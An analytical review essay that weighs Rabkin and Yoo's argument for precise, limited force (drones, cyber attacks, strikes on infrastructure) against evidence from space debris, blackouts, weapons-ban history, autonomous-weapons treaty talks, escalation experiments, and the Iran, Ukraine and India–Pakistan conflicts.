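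On this point, Rabkin and Yoo's case is a little stronger than they make it. They describe the Outer Space Treaty as reserving all of outer space for "peaceful purposes", but Article IV applies that requirement only to the moon and other celestial bodies. Article IX is less favorable to them, because it requires states to have due regard for one another's interests in space and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

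Debris is one obvious form of interference. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving 35,000 fragments that travelled at 16,000 miles an hour and threatened other countries' satellites. Debris can also endanger people the attacker never targeted. When Russia destroyed an old satellite in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

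Rabkin and Yoo recommend "soft kill" weapons, which jam a satellite, blind its sensors with a laser or take over its controls. These weapons need not create debris, and the satellite can often resume service after the crisis. The United States moved partly in this direction in 2022, when it promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

A soft kill can still do harm on the ground. Ships, aircraft and ambulances navigate by GPS, and many telephone networks and power grids use its time signal. Rabkin and Yoo admit that losing GPS would disrupt transport, but write that "no one dies". That is a risky assumption about GPS, though it may be true if a television satellite fails for a day.

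Rabkin and Yoo accept some limits in space, mainly to avoid a nuclear war. They would leave early-warning satellites alone, because an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear strike. They also suggest that the United States propose a ban on orbital weapons that hit targets on the ground. Such a ban would be fairly easy to verify, and the United States has other ways to hit those targets.

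### Power stations instead of barracks

Rabkin and Yoo's main legal proposal, in chapter 5, is that states should prefer to attack civilian infrastructure rather than military facilities when attacking infrastructure takes less force and is less likely to cause serious death and destruction.

The principle of distinction protects a power station that supplies only homes, even from an attack that would hurt nobody, but it does not protect a barracks with fifty sleeping soldiers inside. Rabkin and Yoo would drop the principle for property and ask instead whether the harm from an attack, including military deaths, significantly outweighs its benefits in ending the conflict sooner and with less destruction. Pressure on the enemy's leaders would count as a benefit, which it does not now. On this test the power station is the better target. The proposal is morally attractive because the present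 rules give very little weight to the lives of enemy soldiers.

The law Rabkin and Yoo propose would not permit the deliberate killing of civilians. It would also keep the older protection for hospitals, religious buildings and historic monuments, unless the enemy uses them for military purposes.

NATO came close to applying the proposed rule in 1999. On the night of 2 May, its aircraft dropped graphite filaments on Serbian electrical installations, causing short circuits that blacked out Belgrade and much of the country. Engineers soon restored most of the supply, but later that month NATO returned with explosives and did more lasting damage. It defended the attacks by arguing that the grid also powered the Serbian army's command posts and air defences. But Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, said he had wanted the power and water off on the first night so that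 Belgrade's leading citizens would ask President Slobodan Milošević what the war was for.

Rabkin and Yoo say that military lawyers "turned somersaults" to justify such attacks, and that governments should admit that they hit civilian targets to apply pressure. They have a point, since nearly every national grid supplies some military base. But requiring a military use at least lets lawyers reject targets that have none, and Rabkin and Yoo's rule would remove that check. It is also unclear how much the blackouts achieved. By the time Milošević gave in, he had also lost Russia's support and faced a possible ground invasion.

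The book treats the effects of limited cyber attacks on infrastructure as mostly an inconvenience. Vitkowsky objects that blackouts kill people, because traffic lights fail, emergency crews arrive late and hospital patients are at risk. As he was writing, Texas hospitals were moving infants out of intensive care before Hurricane Harvey, for fear that a power cut would stop their respirators.

Unintended blackouts support his view. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, who study public health, estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, although it lasted little more than a day. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, press reports linked at least seven deaths to the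 outage. Carbon monoxide from a generator killed three of the seven, all members of one family.

Some of the Texans would have died in the storm even with power, and an attacker could choose mild weather and a short outage. Even so, a day without power in a city the size of New York could kill several times as many people as the American cruise missiles that struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, which killed fewer than twenty by Syrian accounts. Nearly all of the dead in the city would be civilians. If so, the air base would be the better target on Rabkin and Yoo's own test.

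In chapter 1, Rabkin and Yoo prefer flexible standards to fixed rules because later commanders and judges will know more than the treaty's drafters did. But they also say that no central institution can apply international law uniformly, so in practice the attacker would usually decide whether its own strikes met the test. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. Under the looser rule, their lawyers could argue that the strikes were a humane way to shorten the war.

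### Do bans on useful weapons fail?

Many critics would rather ban some of these weapons than loosen the rules on targets. Rabkin and Yoo reply that such bans fail when a weapon is useful. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, condemned the crossbow, and the German king Conrad III made using it punishable by death. Commanders kept using it because it could pierce a knight's armour. In the First World War, the Allies demanded that German submarines let civilians leave a ship before sinking it. A submarine that did so lost the advantage of surprise, and Germany eventually refused.

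Rabkin and Yoo admit exceptions, including poison gas on the battlefield and blinding lasers. They argue that states accept limits when a weapon causes suffering out of proportion to its military value, or when neither side would gain if both used it. They think robots and cyber weapons are different because they make force more precise and give some states a much larger advantage than others.

This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was not worth keeping is that states gave it up. Blinding lasers are also a problem for the book's claim that regulation has to wait for experience, since states banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The record on land mines is mixed. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, even though these weapons are cheap and useful. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved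 to leave it because they feared Russia.

The ban on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year.

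Russia objected, and the convention works by consensus. On 21 November the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

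As Rabkin and Yoo predicted, large arms producers have so far refused to commit to a ban. But most of the governments in Geneva wanted a treaty, and a few blocked it under the consensus rule. The majority could still write one elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, but the treaty might still be useful. The United States never joined the mine treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 and stopped exporting them until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

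## Has limited force taken the place of larger wars?

Rabkin and Yoo predict that states will use force more often, but that more crises will end in a settlement and total harm will fall. This is a much bolder claim than that a guided missile does less damage than a load of unguided bombs. The missile usually does do less damage in a single attack on one target, but more people could still die overall if attacks became frequent enough or escalated often enough.

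World totals so far fit only half of the prediction. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that counts wars, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a series that begins in 1946. It put deaths from organised violence that year at about 160,000, well above its figure for 2017, when the book came out. These totals cannot show what would have happened without drones and cyber weapons, so it helps to look at how governments behave when they have these weapons.

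### Does cheaper force mean more force?

Many critics fear that governments will use force too readily when it seems to carry little risk. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they make governments think they are running less risk. Rabkin and Yoo quote similar warnings from UN human rights experts and American security analysts, and they largely accept the premise. They reply in the book's conclusion that the defenders of international order are not "too quick to act, but too hesitant".

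Rabkin and Yoo argue that early force prevents something worse. In chapter 2 they compare this to how more active policing reduced violent crime in American cities. But police answer to courts, and the people they arrest don't have forces of their own to retaliate with, as Russia and China do.

One of the book's main examples of early force is Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating. Rabkin and Yoo think Israel was right not to wait, but they write that Saddam Hussein was "on his way to a nuclear weapon" by 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid was partly responsible, because Saddam responded with a secret and much larger weapons programme. Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor turned out better, since Syria never rebuilt it. Early force therefore has a mixed record even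 against nuclear programmes, where the case for it is strongest.

Low risk also changes who has to agree to a war. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, a review essay on the book, Perez (2019) asks, "Will the irrelevance of mass forces make mass voters irrelevant too?" Perez notes that ancient Athens relied on free citizens to row its warships. A government that fights with machines needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to win their support.

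American practice gives him some support. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep forces in "hostilities" without congressional approval. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs from Latin America. Those strikes had killed more than a hundred people by the end of the year.

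Yoo has long defended broad presidential war powers, but he objected to the boat strikes, telling Politico that there had to be a line between crime and war. His complaint was about the choice of target, not the weapon. Still, the strikes are close to what the critics feared, because the attackers ran almost no risk and the government began killing people whom the Coast Guard would previously have arrested.

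### What happens after a drone or cyber attack?

If states use force more often, each use must be less likely to grow into a war for the thesis to hold. Experiments offer some support for this. In Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Some groups were told that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, but the scenarios were otherwise nearly identical. He explains in War on the Rocks that the games with drones led to less escalation. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation during crises, which is close to what Rabkin and Yoo predict.

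Much the same happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension between the two countries. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft having no crew. President Trump approved air strikes in response but cancelled them at the last moment, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyber attack on Iranian military computers instead, which is the kind of substitute the book recommends.

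According to Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Rabkin and Yoo use the same image and welcome the extra rungs as places to stop before a larger war. But more rungs also make it easier to start a confrontation. Suppose two rivals have two armed crises a decade, each with a 5% chance of becoming a war. They can expect one war a century. If drones cut the chance to 2% but raise the number of crises to ten a decade, they can expect two. Lin-Greenberg's games measure the risk within a crisis but don't measure how often crises occur.

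The games also test how a government reacts to losing a drone. But coercion works only if the government under drone attack stays calm and makes concessions, and it may care as much about its dead as if a pilot had killed them.

Research on cyber attacks comes closer to testing the victim's reaction. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred a more aggressive response. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios that varied the type of attack and the damage it did. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a conventional one, even when the damage was comparable.

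A victim that stays calm may also feel little pressure to give in. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov looked for signs of such pressure by comparing about 1,800 cyber attacks with some 26,000 military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. The cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and the hackers had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Many of the attacks were fairly simple, such as blocking websites, so a more sophisticated campaign might have more effect.

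Cyber weapons may be less calming when they threaten a nuclear arsenal. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players. Players who feared that an enemy could hack their nuclear command systems did not rush to use their weapons. Players who could hack the enemy's systems posed the greater danger, because confidence in that access encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This finding is worrying for a strategy that depends on leaders trusting precise weapons.

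### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran is the hardest test for the book, because Rabkin and Yoo had already counted it as a success. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated that the Stuxnet virus disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. In chapter 2, Rabkin and Yoo write that Stuxnet might also have given the United States a stronger bargaining position in later nuclear talks, though they think Obama wasted the advantage.

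The delay to Iran's programme was probably shorter than the few years Rabkin and Yoo suggest. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran also retaliated quietly. Hackers linked to Iran began disrupting American banks in 2011, and the book mentions Iran's suspected role in the attack on Saudi Aramco a year later.

The 2015 nuclear deal, which owed much to sanctions, achieved far more than the virus. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually rebuilt its programme.

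In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, near Baghdad airport. Iran gave some warning and then fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq. More than a hundred American soldiers suffered brain injuries, but none died, and both governments stopped there. The exchange looks like a success for limited force, although a few hours after the launch an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American counterattack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

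Vitkowsky anticipated this kind of problem in his 2017 review, arguing that precise strikes need not have precise political effects and that an attack meant as a restrained signal might turn into "full-on conflict". The missiles that killed Soleimani hit the cars they were aimed at, but Washington could not control what frightened Iranian soldiers did five days later.

Chapter 5 describes a hypothetical attack by Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites using advanced drones, which would put no pilots at risk. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, its agents used small drones smuggled into Iran to hit air defences and missile launchers, but piloted jets did most of the bombing. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers, each with a crew of two, dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal on buried enrichment sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in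 Qatar after giving notice, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to its government, and about 30 in Israel.

The American part of this war fits the thesis quite well, because the United States bombed Iran for one night and Iran's reply was deliberately harmless. But Iran also had few good ways to continue, since Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and, the year before, its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. The ceasefire also didn't settle the dispute. Iran restricted international inspections, and the inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.

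On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Shipping largely stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. By the time the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, the war had killed more people in Iran than the 2025 war had.

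Over sixteen years, the force used against Iran grew from Stuxnet, a computer virus that hurt nobody, to a war that killed the country's head of state. Stuxnet did not necessarily start this escalation, and the collapse of the nuclear deal and the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 probably mattered more. But the small attacks neither produced a lasting settlement nor prevented the larger war.

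Yoo defended both the killing of Soleimani and the June 2025 bombing as lawful uses of presidential power. His defence concerns who may order an attack and does not depend on whether such attacks prevent larger wars.

### Ukraine and the mass-produced drone

In the preface, Rabkin and Yoo write that technology is moving military development away from "draft armies equipped with simple, yet lethal, mass-produced weapons". In Ukraine, technology has done nearly the opposite. The war's typical weapon is a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive to its target while the operator steers by camera. Ukraine alone built about two million drones in 2024.

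Both armies still needed large numbers of men. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in 2022, and Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Both countries still field the kind of mass army that Perez feared would become irrelevant, and they have added drones to it.

Both armies in Ukraine use precise weapons, but their losses are enormous. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that up to 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. Drone operators watch the front so closely that they can quickly hit soldiers who move in the open. This makes it hard for either army to advance, so precision has probably helped prolong the fighting.

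Precision has not reliably protected civilians either. UN monitors found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025, up from 226 the year before. The drones' operators can often see whom they are about to hit. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone units had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

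Ukraine's experience also casts doubt on the idea that small attacks lead to settlements. Between 2014 and 2022 Russia tried many of the options between words and full-scale war, including disguised troops, local proxies and repeated cyber attacks. In December 2015 its hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. None of this produced a lasting settlement, and Russia then invaded. Its later missile and drone attacks on the electricity grid were far more destructive than the attacks on infrastructure that the book proposes, but they had the same aim of putting pressure on the population, and three winters of blackouts did not make Ukraine surrender.

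Drones did not cause the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin probably wanted more than any Ukrainian government could concede, and Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of artillery shells. Rabkin and Yoo could also reply that Western governments never tried their strategy, since those governments answered Russia's seizure of Crimea mainly with sanctions. That reply is fair, but an American cyber attack in 2014 might have provoked Putin instead of deterring him.

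The book's argument holds up better at sea. Chapter 5 predicts that a small unmanned vessel could become "a seaborne IED", or improvised bomb. Ukraine had almost no navy left, but it used explosive drone boats and missiles to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, which helped grain ships keep using Odesa and nearby ports. This was a major success for cheap weapons, but they worked mainly by sinking or threatening warships. The campaign is therefore better evidence that such weapons can weaken an enemy's forces than that they can bring about a settlement.

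### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits the thesis most closely. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps, and said it had avoided military facilities to keep the attack limited. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two countries sent hundreds of drones across the border and fired missiles at each other's air bases, then agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

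Fewer than a hundred people died in these four days, by the two governments' own counts. Their 1999 war over the Kargil district of Kashmir, fought mostly with infantry and artillery, killed about a thousand soldiers even by the lowest estimates. Neither government sent in an army in 2025, but both could tell their publics that they had hit back hard.

Drones may not be the reason the conflict stayed limited, though. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, which gave them a strong reason to stop. American officials pressed them to stop, and Trump announced the ceasefire, although India insists that the two militaries arranged it directly. Also, crewed aircraft launched many of India's most important missiles.

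A similar crisis in February 2019 ended within days, although both sides relied on crewed jets. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, which by Lin-Greenberg's reasoning should have made escalation more likely. But two days later Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, sent the pilot home, a gesture of peace he could not have made if the aircraft had been a drone, and the crisis faded.

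The 2025 ceasefire did not resolve the dispute. India kept a 1960 treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus rivers suspended, and its government said it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. India's reprisals have also grown. In 2016 it sent soldiers a short distance across the line that divides Kashmir, and in 2019 it bombed one site inside Pakistan. In 2025 it hit nine sites and then several air bases, including one near the headquarters of the Pakistani army. Each crisis ended quickly, which may have persuaded both governments that they could safely go further the next time.
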